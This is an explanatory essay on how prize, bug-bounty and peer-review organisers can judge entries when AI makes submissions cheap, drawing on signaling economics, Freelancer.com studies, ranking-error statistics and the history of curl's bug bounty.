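# Judging prizes and bounties when AI systems can flood them with entries

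## How prizes are judged, and why cheap entries change the task

A prize is a reward for the best entry in a competition, or for the first entry to meet a stated goal. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for every valid entry of a stated kind. The most familiar example is the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its software. Academic conferences usually don't pay authors, but they are similar in that researchers submit papers and a committee accepts some of them. Here, "entry" means a prize submission, a bug report or a paper.

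An open call lets an organiser draw on people it has never heard of and pay only for results, but somebody has to judge the entries. AI agents can now produce a plausible entry for a few dollars, while the supply of expert judging time has hardly grown. The time available for judging therefore limits what an organiser can get from a prize.

### From call to payment

*What Is a Challenge Competition?*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes a prize in three steps: an agency announces a problem, participants submit solutions, and the agency evaluates them and rewards the best. A fuller account has six stages: call, entry, triage, full judging, appeal and payment.

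A prize's announcement determines most of the later process. For US federal prizes, the U.S. Code requires a public notice giving the subject, the eligibility rules, the registration process, the prize amount and the basis for choosing a winner. The *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), a handbook from the US General Services Administration, tells judges to use only the criteria in the announcement. Most entries arrive in the last two days before the deadline. They may then go through triage, a quick first sorting that decides which ones get full judging. *Select and Train Contest Judges*, an archived guide for US agencies, allowed staff to do this sorting and send only the best entries to the judges, as long as at least two people reviewed each one.

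For full judging, GSA recommends a written protocol, training for the judges, a fixed number of reviews per entry and a rule for ties. The protocol also protects the organiser if an entrant challenges the result. A losing entrant in the Federal Trade Commission's Robocall Challenge did so at the Government Accountability Office and in the US Court of Federal Claims, and the commission won the case in 2015. Before paying, the organiser checks that the winner is eligible. Judging and these checks can cost as much as the prize money, or more.

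A bounty has no deadline, so reports join a queue. HackerOne runs bounties for other firms, and its *How Hai Triage Works* describes its current procedure. An AI system looks at each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. It may forward the report to human analysts for validation, leave it for a human to sort, or, when its confidence is high enough, close it or ask the sender for more information. An analyst who finds the report valid writes up how to reproduce the flaw, then suggests a severity rating and a payment from the client's published table. The client makes the final decision. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for instance, the software company's own staff review HackerOne's validation and look for duplicates before they accept a report. A sender who disagrees with a verdict can ask for another look, and HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* mentions a mediation team for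 such disputes. Verdicts also affect the sender's reputation score. Under the scale in HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds 7 points, one with no valid issue subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10.

Conferences let authors respond to reviews before deciding which papers to accept. According to NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), reviewers at the machine-learning conference had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, then wrote an initial assessment. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to respond, and two weeks of discussion followed. The organisers acknowledge in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that acceptance depends largely on the area chair's judgment in combining the reviews. Some conferences also screen for weak papers before authors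 respond. At CoRL, a robotics conference, a paper becomes a candidate for rejection without an author response if neither the area chair nor any reviewer scores it "weak accept" or better.

Judges can assess a bug report on its own, because the flaw either exists or does not. A prize for the best entry requires comparing entries, so the organiser cannot safely pay anyone until the judges have dealt with all of them.

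### Two kinds of error

Judging capacity is the number of entries that the judges can assess properly in the time they have. The valid share is the fraction of entries that deserve the reward or a full reading. Once entries exceed capacity, the organizers have to triage them somehow, which leads to false rejections, where a good entry is turned away, and false acceptances, where a bad one is advanced or rewarded.

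Suppose 1,000 entries arrive and 50 of them (5%) deserve a full reading. A triage step that removes 90% of the worthless entries, and mistakenly removes 10% of the good ones, leaves 95 worthless entries and 45 good ones. The judges now have 140 entries to read instead of 1,000, and 32% of those are good, but triage has rejected five good entries.

Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much harm each error does. Casey Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, another bounty company, explains in *Needle problem?* (2026) that the designers put avoiding false rejections above almost everything else. A false acceptance at triage wastes an hour of somebody's time, while a false rejection leaves the flaw open and discourages a capable researcher from reporting again. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. So Bugcrowd gave every plausible report the benefit of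 the doubt. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but it depended on reports rarely being both plausible and wrong.

When a prize has only one winner, most false rejections do the organiser little harm, because the rejected entries would have lost anyway. But an organiser who rejects the entry that should have won loses most of the benefit the prize was meant to bring.

### Why open entry used to be affordable

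A federal prize for building innovation networks is one example of the workload judges used to face. According to IDA, a US research institute, it drew more than 160 entries, 141 of them eligible, and had 71 judges and 18 awards. That is about two eligible entries per judge, or four readings each if two people read every entry. With ten times the entries and the same panel, each judge would have about forty readings.

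The work of writing an entry, not any rule, kept the number of entries down. A serious entry took days of skilled effort, which weak entrants mostly had no reason to put in, so a polished entry was some evidence that its author was capable. Any rule that makes weak entrants stay away or reveal themselves is called screening, and the effort of writing had the same effect without anyone having to design it.

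The standard account of why this works is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an economics paper about employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring. In his example, a worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

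Nobody gains by stopping partway or by going past the threshold, so each worker picks either zero or *y\**. A Group I worker who reaches the threshold gets 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 available for doing nothing if *y\** is above 1. A Group II worker gets 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only Group II workers reach it, which confirms the employer's belief about education. This works even if education teaches nothing, as long as it costs able people less. Spence calls this cost difference the critical assumption, because without it everyone invests in the signal in the same way and it distinguishes no one.

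For a prize, *y* can stand for the amount of work in an entry. AI can break the sorting of strong entrants from weak ones in two ways. First, it can reduce the effort everyone needs to produce that work. If both groups need a hundredth of the effort they used to, the threshold that separates them moves from between 1 and 2 to between 100 and 200, so the organiser would have to demand and read a hundred times as much work. Second, AI can close the gap between the groups. If weak and strong entrants need the same effort to produce the same work, no threshold separates them.

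### What happened when tailoring became free

Job applications offer the best measurement so far. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, spanning ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, they had an AI model score it from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post. The other four covered such things as grammar and relevant experience. Proposals copied almost entirely from the same worker's other applications got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more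 than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT, the market largely fit Spence's argument. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Proposals that workers spent longer on got higher scores, even among proposals by the same person, and time spent also predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

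By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in score was worth $14.85. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.88 on the 18-point scale, against 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. Scores no longer predicted a five-star finish. Time spent still did, but employers cannot see it. Scores also varied more than before, so a judge who goes by polish can still rank proposals confidently, even though the differences in score no longer help predict the outcome.

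Applications per job also rose, from an average of 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after, while the number that employers appear to have considered rose from about 12 to about 17.

Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which written proposals no longer carried any signal. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were still about as well off, because the weaker workers also charged less. A sponsor offering a fixed purse would not get that saving, since the purse stays the same when a weaker entrant wins.

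These last figures come from a simulated extreme, and the observed market changed less. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed 5.8 million applications on the same site through the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Workers who had written generic letters gained most from the tool, so the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed, which is the second of the two failures in Spence's terms. Employers put more weight on work histories, which are harder to fake and which newcomers lack. Overall hiring, job completion and wages did not detectably change over the next five months. A separate study, *Labor market signals (2026)*, also found that AI help improved weaker applicants' letters most, but the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention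 to, and they brought no extra interviews.

How far this carries over to prizes is uncertain. The average proposal before ChatGPT took a minute and a half, whereas a research entry might have taken weeks, so AI could save more effort on research entries. But prize judges usually see the work itself, not just a pitch for it. The loss of polish as evidence carries over best, along with the growth of submissions beyond what judges have time to review.

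### Three kinds of flood

More entries can mean quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

The entries in the pile may be worthless but look good. Obvious junk takes seconds to close. According to Ellis, the burdensome reports are those that might be real but turn out to be nothing after a skilled person spends an hour ruling them out. Charging for entry, demanding evidence or filtering with AI can all help in this case, because the aim is to keep such entries away from the judges or make them quick to dismiss.

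The finding in a duplicate entry is genuine, and the sender may have done honest work with no way of knowing that someone else had reported it first. HackerOne also counts reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves several of them. Cheap AI probably makes duplicates more common, since many people now use similar models on the same target. A payment refunded to everyone who enters in good faith will not discourage duplicates. It would help more to publish known findings, group similar entries early and state who gets paid when two people find the same thing.

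There may also be more valid entries than anyone can act on. Ellis cites figures from a talk by Joe Miller on Microsoft's queue for security reports. Submissions had risen tenfold, to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. That is still about 2,400 such reports a month, each of which takes an engineer at least an hour to rule out. A perfect filter would remove them but leave about 7,600 others. If that is still too many, the organiser needs more people to do the fixing, a narrower call for entries or a firm order of priority.

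Ellis objects to restricting who may report flaws, arguing that a real flaw is a risk whether or not the company has time to read the report. This objection is strong for security bounties but weaker for research prizes, where leaving a good entry unread wastes the work but is seldom dangerous.

### Results a machine can check

Some results need little judgment. GSA gives the fastest possible algorithm as an example of something judges can assess objectively, and notes that one contest may need both objective criteria and criteria that rest on expert opinion. Judges can time a program on test data, and proof-checking software can accept or reject a formal proof, so the expense of judging a thousand such entries is mostly computing. There is no equivalent test for an essay on which research direction deserves funding.

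Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models peer review mathematically. The editor in the model can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good its author is. When papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate ambitious work. To identify the strong researchers, the editor then has to demand still more ambitious papers, which take longer to review. Past a certain point, making papers even easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor uses reviewers as well as possible. Easier production never does harm if the editor can observe quality directly. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an organiser gains a great deal from making even part of a contest checkable by machine.

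Many entries can be checked only in part. A proof of concept, meaning working code or steps that demonstrate a claimed flaw, can quickly show that the flaw exists. Microsoft's engineers need an hour to show that a claimed flaw does not exist. Someone also has to decide whether a correct result is worth paying for. HackerOne, for example, marks reports as "informative" when their contents are true but call for no action.

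### What the organiser has to decide

Planning starts with estimating how many entries to expect, what share of them will be valid and how many hours of judging are available. GSA advises agencies to plan for a large number of entries but considers an unmanageable number unlikely. Recent experience at bug bounties, conferences and juried contests suggests otherwise. A few organisers have temporarily stopped accepting entries, as the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did in 2023 (*AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Schneier on Security).

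The organiser then has to decide what each entry must contain so that a bad one is quick to reject. The next decision is whether to charge entrants, and how. The organiser keeps an entry fee whatever the verdict, but returns a deposit to entrants who acted in good faith or sent something valid. A burn is a cryptocurrency fee that the system destroys so that nobody earns from it. The organiser can also set a quota, which caps the entries from one person or account, but must then find a way to tell people apart. If there are still too many entries, an AI judge, a model that scores, sorts or rejects entries, can handle some of them, and the organiser must decide whether it may reject any without human review. Finally, the organiser must divide the human judges' time between the early rounds and the shortlist, the entries that survive to receive full judging. Almost all of these choices belong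 in the call for entries, because an organiser who discovers the flood after the deadline has little freedom to change the rules.

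## Estimating the load before opening a prize

Before publishing a call, organizers don't know exactly how many entries will arrive or how many will be good, but rough estimates will show whether their plan is off by 10% or by a factor of 25.

### Judging hours and expected entries

Judging capacity is the number of judges times the hours each can give, divided by the hours an entry takes. Ten judges with 40 hours each have 400 hours, enough to read 200 entries at 2 hours each. Reading 5,000 entries once would take 10,000 hours, so the organiser would need 250 judges. If two judges must read every entry, the original panel can handle only 100 entries.

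Skimming helps less than one might expect. Spending five minutes on each of 5,000 entries would take 417 hours, which is more than the panel has. Spending one minute on each would take 83 hours and leave time to read about 158 entries properly, or 3% of the total, and the judges would have chosen those after a one-minute skim.

Recruiting more judges also takes work. Achim cites data from a large journal submission system, where the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. At the 2024 rate, an organiser would have to send about 45 invitations to recruit ten judges, although more people might accept if they were paid.

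The number of entries is harder to predict, but the purse and the cost of entering give a rough ceiling. An entrant who cares only about money enters when the purse times the chance of winning exceeds the cost. If all entrants have the same chance, entering is worthwhile until the number of entries reaches the purse divided by the cost of one entry. For a $50,000 prize, that is 200 entries if each costs $250 to produce and 5,000 if each costs $10. The actual number may be lower because many potential entrants will never hear of the prize, or higher because some people enter for prestige or overrate their chances. The calculation is still useful for comparing plans, since doubling the purse or halving the cost of an entry doubles the ceiling.

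### The cost of finding a valid entry

The judging time per valid entry is the time per entry divided by the share of entries that are valid. If each report takes an hour to judge, a bounty needs about 7 hours of judging per valid report when 15% are valid, and 20 hours when 5% are. The valid share fell by about that much in the bounty for curl, an open-source program for transferring data. If an hour of staff time costs $100, such a fall raises the cost of identifying each valid report from $667 to $2,000, before the company pays the reporter anything. The company may be getting no fewer valid reports than before, but finding fifteen among 300 takes three times as long as finding fifteen among 100.

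The review time needed to find one valid entry rises fastest when the share of valid entries is already low. If each entry takes an hour to review, a drop in that share from 50% to 40% adds half an hour per valid entry, while a drop from 5% to 4% adds five hours.

Staff spend nearly all of this time ruling out invalid reports. If 5% of reports are valid, there are 19 invalid reports for each valid one. If staff could dismiss an invalid report in ten minutes and still spent an hour on a valid one, finding each valid report would take a little over 4 hours instead of 20. Dismissing invalid reports faster therefore saves far more time than confirming valid ones faster.

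A bounty also lacks a fixed purse's limit on how many entries are worth sending, because one more report does not reduce what the others can earn. If a valid report pays $500 and AI can produce a report for $5, sending reports is profitable as long as more than 1% of them are valid. Unless the rules give them one, reporters have no financial reason to stop before the valid share falls to 1%. At that point, with each report taking an hour to review, the company spends 100 hours for each valid one.

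An organiser with entries from an earlier round can estimate the share of valid entries by having judges read a random sample in full. The sample has to be fairly large. If 5 of 100 sampled entries are valid, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. At an hour per entry, judges would then spend between 9 and 50 hours for each valid entry they find.

### Few good entries among many

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good entries and 5% of bad ones. With 200 entries, of which 10 are good, the judge passes 9 good entries and about 10 bad ones, so roughly half of the entries that pass are good. With 5,000 entries and still only 10 good ones, the judge passes 9 good entries and about 250 bad ones, so fewer than 4% of the entries that pass are good, even though the judge is just as accurate.

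For the shortlist to return to an even mix of good and bad entries, the judge would have to pass only 9 of the 4,990 bad ones, or about one in 550, without rejecting any more good ones. Whether a shortlist will be usable therefore depends as much on the share of entries that are valid as on the judge's accuracy.

This trouble arises because the share of good entries falls, not simply because the field grows. If the 5,000 entries included 250 good ones, the judge would pass 225 good entries and about 238 bad ones, nearly the same mix as in the small field. The organiser would be short of judging hours but could trust a pass about as much as before.

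A second reading of all 259 entries that passed would take over 500 hours, more than the whole panel has. If the second judge erred independently at the same rates as the first, about 8 good entries and 12 bad ones would remain. Independence is unlikely, though, because the bad entries that got past the first judge tend to be the ones that look good. If the second judge passes 30% of them instead of 5%, about 75 bad entries would remain alongside the 8 good ones.

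### Luck at the top of the ranking

When judges rank entries by score, the top entry is likely to be one that the judge overrated, because a score reflects both the entry's quality and the judge's error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions in general. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated.

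Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, each estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation *s*. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85*s* too high. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. Their 2007 *Correction* to the paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is *s*, the option with the highest estimate is overrated by 0.54*s* on average and is the best one 73% of the time. When the spacing is 2*s*, the figures are 0.21*s* and 92%.

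A flood has the opposite effect, because it adds many entries of much the same low quality. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected value of the largest of *n* independent normal errors as (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. The middle column of the table applies this formula to worthless entries. The last column gives the chance that a single good entry outranks all of them, if its true quality is 3*s* above theirs and its score has the same kind of error.

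| Worthless entries | Error of the luckiest | Chance that the good entry ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5*s* too high | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* too high | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.9*s* too high | 21% |

If entries are scored on a ten-point scale with an error *s* of one point, the luckiest of 100 worthless entries that each deserve a 4 would score about 6.5, and the luckiest of 10,000 would score about 7.9. A good entry that deserves a 7 gets a 7 on average, so it usually loses in the larger field. The luckiest error grows slowly with the number of entries, but the increase from 2.5*s* to 3.9*s* is enough here to change the likely winner. The exact multiples will differ in practice because real scoring scales have a top mark and real errors are not exactly normal.

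More entries can improve the result. If the new entries vary in quality as much as the old ones did, the best of them will often be better than anything in the smaller field. When true quality varies as much as the judges' errors do, about half of the top entry's scoring lead over the average reflects true quality, so the top scorer among 10,000 such entries is better, on average, than the top scorer among 100. The harm comes from entries that have no chance of being good and can win only by luck.

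Entries that are hard to judge also get an advantage. The blogger titotal illustrates this in *The best cause will disappoint you* with a simulated charity evaluator, in which options with more uncertain estimates can rank above better ones. If the judges' errors are twice as large for speculative theory as for experiments, the luckiest of 100 worthless theory entries scores 5*s* too high, compared with 2.5*s* for the luckiest of 100 worthless experiments.

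Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each score for its likely error before ranking. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the method in less technical terms. In the simplest version, the organiser moves every score towards the average of the field, with less reliable scores moving further. Suppose the average quality is 4 and true quality has a standard deviation of 1. A score of 7 with a standard error of 1 becomes 5.5, while a score of 8 with a standard error of 2 becomes 4.8, so the entry with the lower raw score ranks higher. If every score has the same error, the order does not change, but the adjusted scores still help the organiser decide whether any entry is good enough to win.

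### What averaging can and cannot fix

If *k* judges score each entry and their errors are independent, the error of the average score is *s*/√*k*. Using four judges instead of one halves the error but requires four times as many readings. The luckiest of 10,000 worthless entries then scores 1.9*s* too high, and the good entry in the table ranks first 98% of the time instead of 21%.

However, judges often make the same mistakes. They may all like fluent prose, or all miss the same gap in an argument. If half the variance in each judge's error is common to the whole panel, four judges reduce the error only to 0.79*s*, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.71*s*. A shared bias affects the ranking only if it favours some entries over others, and entrants who know what the judges like can use AI to write for it.

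Averaging also fails when entries are near copies that share a hidden flaw. A flaw that escapes one judge will probably escape the next, so all the copies rise together and fill the shortlist. The table does not cover this case because it assumes a separate error for each entry. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper about random graphs, includes the general result that, for large numbers of normal errors with the same spread, independent errors give the highest expected maximum. A thousand copies with one shared error will therefore have a lower maximum error, on average, than a thousand unrelated entries, but if the judges miss the shared flaw, they will overrate all thousand copies.

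When the errors come from the reading itself, for example because one judge is tired and another is generous, each copy is another chance to get a generous judge. Somebody who submits 100 copies of a worthless entry can expect the best of them to score 2.5*s* too high. An organiser who spots the copies can average their scores into one, which has an error of only *s*/10.

### When noisy verdicts attract weak entries

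The calculations so far treat the number of entries and the accuracy of the judges as unrelated. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models how each affects the other at scientific journals.

In their model, an elite journal has room for a fixed fraction of a research community's papers. Each author has one paper and a rough private sense of how good it is. Submitting has a cost *c*, which includes the delay if the journal rejects the paper, and acceptance is worth *v*. An author submits if the chance of acceptance is at least *c*/*v*. The journal sees only a review score, the paper's quality plus a random error, and sets the minimum score for acceptance so that it exactly fills its space.

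When reviewers make larger errors, acceptance depends more on luck. Strong papers become less certain to get in and weak ones have a better chance, so authors who would have stayed away submit. In one of the paper's examples, the journal has room for 20% of papers, acceptance is worth five times the cost of submitting, and authors' and reviewers' errors are each as large as the spread in true quality. Solving the model's equations for that case gives about 55% of authors submitting, which rises to about 65% if the reviewers' errors double.

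Making entry easier has a larger effect. Only the ratio of *v* to *c* matters in the model, so halving *c*, the burden of submitting, has the same effect as doubling *v*, the reward. Either change raises the share of authors who submit from 55% to about 74%, even if reviewers stay just as accurate.

Editors prefer their most accurate reviewers. When submissions rise, they must either give those reviewers more work or turn to less accurate ones. Both make the verdicts noisier, which attracts still more weak papers. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models the error as growing as a power of the number of papers that go to review, a form motivated by data from the machine-learning conference ICLR. If the power were one half, for instance, four times as many papers would double the error.

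The loop adds more when accuracy falls faster. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), the preprint of Bergstrom and Gross's article, gives an example in which the reviewers' error is 0.25 plus the square root of the share of papers under review. In that example, halving the cost of submitting raises the share of authors who submit to about 76%, compared with 74% if accuracy had not changed. Most of the increase comes directly from the lower cost. In principle the process could continue until every author submits everything, but Bergstrom and Gross think this unlikely under reasonable assumptions.

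They also argue that the loop slows recovery from a one-time surge, because verdicts are still noisy and submissions stay above normal for a while after the original cause has gone. For an annual prize, one badly judged round could bring weak entrants back the next year. Resubmission makes this problem worse. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) finds that a conference that sets its bar at exactly the quality it wants will usually accept worse papers, because authors can keep resubmitting until they get generous reviewers. A weak entry with a 5% chance in each round has a 23% chance of getting through at least once in five rounds.

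Journals have trouble escaping the loop partly because their reviewers are unpaid, so they can't attract more by raising wages. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that publishers could break it by paying enough to keep review quality constant as submissions rise. A prize organiser can budget for this from the start. But the model is too optimistic for prizes in another respect. In the model, each author has exactly one paper, so submissions can never exceed the number of authors, whereas an entrant with AI agents can send hundreds of entries.

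### Why better production can mean less verified knowledge

In Achim's model in *The Verification Bottleneck*, peer review can get worse because a submission reveals less about the person who made it, even if the number of submissions does not change.

The editor sees how ambitious a submission is, which Achim calls its scope, but only the researchers know their own quality. Before anyone submits, the editor announces a rule that assigns a depth of review to each level of scope. Review establishes which claims hold up, and Achim calls the expected scientific value of those claims "verified value". It rises with the researcher's quality, the scope of the work and the depth of the review. Researchers want their work to produce verified value, but drafting that work takes them effort.

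An ambitious paper takes longer to review to the same depth. In Achim's worked example, the planned reviewing time is scope times depth. A sound idea reviewed to depth *r* is confirmed with probability 1 − e^(−λ*r*), where λ measures how quickly evidence turns up, so each further step of depth adds less to that probability than the one before.

The editor would like to direct reviewers towards strong researchers. A weak researcher may then choose an ambitious project simply to get the review that comes with it. The editor's rule works only if

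gain to a weak researcher from the strong researcher's review ≤ extra cost of drafting work of that scope.

AI reduces the right-hand side. A prize can respond by demanding more scope from strong researchers. In one of Achim's examples, the drafting cost grows with the square of scope. If AI cuts that cost to a hundredth, and weak researchers' own projects are small, strong researchers' projects must have ten times the scope to deter weak researchers from imitating them as before. Reviewing those projects to the same depth then takes ten times the planned hours. Achim proves that, as drafting costs keep falling, preserving any fixed advantage for strong work eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

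The editor's other option is to shrink the advantage by giving strong work less review and weak work more. This makes imitation less tempting but wastes reviewing time, because an extra hour on strong work would establish more than an extra hour on weak work. The editor cannot move that hour to the strong work without attracting imitators. Sometimes the editor's best option is to treat both groups alike.

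In Achim's central result, the editor can choose the best combination of these responses. Once drafting takes very little effort, the only remaining threat to the editor's rule is that weak researchers imitate strong ones. If drafting then becomes easier still, any rule that prevents imitation afterward would also have prevented it just before, when imitation was harder, using the same hours and verifying the same amount. Beyond some point, then, easier drafting never increases what a fixed amount of reviewing time can verify, and it may reduce it.

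The loss can be larger when reviewers are volunteers. In the model, reviewers give less time when the average value they verify per hour falls. Suppose the burden on reviewers grows with the square of the time they give, and 1% more reviewing time would raise verified value by 0.5%. A small initial loss then becomes a third larger once reviewers have cut their hours. A prize with a paid panel working fixed hours largely avoids this further loss, but the initial loss remains.

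The decline stops if the editor ends up treating everyone alike, because further cost reductions then change nothing. It continues if strong researchers' work is relatively quicker to review in an ambitious format, because the editor then has a reason to keep separate treatment and keeps making the sacrifices needed to prevent imitation.

These results assume that strong researchers are more willing than weak ones to give up review in exchange for additional scope, and that an hour of review establishes more when it goes to better work. They also assume that drafting costs for any given scope fall towards zero, that very ambitious work takes practically unlimited time to verify, and that AI does not make reviewers' time cheaper. This last assumption seems the most open to challenge, since AI can check code and proofs as well as write them. Achim separately finds that better checking tools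 increase the amount reviewers can verify, as does reliable advance information about quality. Whether a prize gains or loses from AI therefore depends partly on whether checking improves as fast as production. Achim also shows that entry fees that rise with scope can restore the deterrent in some cases.

When the editor can observe quality, easier drafting does no harm because there is no imitation to prevent. It only helps researchers take part, so verified knowledge and reviewing time rise or stay the same. Information about quality therefore becomes more valuable as drafting gets easier.

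Society as a whole may be better off even when verified knowledge falls, because researchers need less effort to produce their work and any reviewers who withdraw have more time for other things. Achim finds that total welfare, counting these savings, can rise or fall. This is little comfort to a prize sponsor, because entrants benefit from easier drafting while the sponsor gets fewer results it can rely on.

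## What happened to bug bounties

The best-documented case of an overloaded bounty is curl's. The software runs on billions of phones, cars and servers, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has posted figures at nearly every stage. He wrote in *curl 8.23.0* that the team judging the reports had six members in October 2026, who are not paid for the role.

### curl's bounty up to January 2026

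curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne's platform. For years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that several software companies support. A reporter could earn roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. In a review after five and a half years, Stenberg counted 477 reports. The team had confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as security flaws and another 92 as ordinary bugs, while 311 described no real problem. It typically replied within an hour and took about 36 hours to confirm that a report described a security flaw.

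Stenberg called the bounty an astounding success, even though two-thirds of the reports were worthless. The worst reports were the quickest to dismiss, usually within a few minutes. But he warned that a long, well-written report could take a lot of time to debunk, and that enough of these would force the project to stop its other work.

By July 2025 the curl team was getting about two reports a week. Only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, and Stenberg classed a fifth as AI "slop". He suspected AI was behind others but couldn't prove it. Three or four of the team's seven members looked at each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, so with 5% valid, the team spent at least 30 hours for every real flaw. Stenberg wrote that some members might have only three hours a week for curl. HackerOne's reputation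 penalties did little to deter newcomers, who could open another account.

In the week before Christmas, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025. He felt he had done nothing but deal with them that week. *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025 mentions a 736-line report. In January, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security flaw, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* on 16 January 2026. By then he had proposed ending the bounty.

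The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. It had been flooded with worthless reports that looked good. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports were valid in earlier years, but less than 5% from the start of 2025. He blamed AI slop, a decline in the reports people wrote themselves, and reporters who argued at length that their findings were critical but wouldn't help fix them.

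It's less clear why curl suffered so much. HackerOne compared curl for Stenberg with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the previous year, curl's volume of reports had risen sharply while theirs had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the reason, but those projects paid too, and he left the question open.

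### What changed when the payments stopped

Submissions to curl fell at first. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 reported the drop, though some slop was still arriving, and two weeks later *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) said the inflow had "dried out substantially". But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, so nobody could tell whether the lack of money or the change of platform had kept people away. GitHub's system lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without restoring the rewards.

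Reports then came in faster than ever, and they were better. The figures for spring 2026 come from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) and *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | Double the 2025 rate, reaching more than one a day | 15–16% |

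Compared with 2025, curl gets twice as many reports and three times the share are valid, so it has about six times as many real flaws to fix. Many of the other reports were useful too. Around 43% of those in 2026 described ordinary bugs, compared with 19% in the bounty's first five and a half years. When someone on social media asked what curl had done to improve the quality of reports, Stenberg replied that the project had changed nothing and the tools had changed.

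Ending the payments therefore didn't keep the volume of reports down. It may have improved their quality, but AI tools got better in the same months, and curl's figures can't be used to separate the two effects. More than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg they were also getting more reports of decent quality, which supports his view that the tools were the main cause.

The problem had changed from worthless reports to more valid reports than a small team could handle. A valid report takes more work than a bad one, because the team has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, publish an advisory and keep in touch with the reporter. On 14 May 2026 the team received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. At the 2025 minimum of 1.5 hours per report, those reports required at least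 27 hours of work before anyone fixed a flaw. By late May, with half the release cycle still to go, the team had confirmed a record twelve flaws for the next release.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. They expected a backlog when they reopened on 3 August. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of August 2026, the first report arrived after half an hour, but only seven came that week, of which the team had confirmed one. The rate was still low in mid-August. Apparently most of the people who might have reported something in July didn't hold it until August. Other security teams that Stenberg belongs to had seen no such lull.

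It didn't last at curl either. By October Stenberg was writing that all the key maintainers were overloaded, and from 26 October the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker and only serious ones privately. Attackers would learn of minor flaws a little earlier, but more people could help assess and fix them. The team could already tell quickly that over 90% of reports were below high severity.

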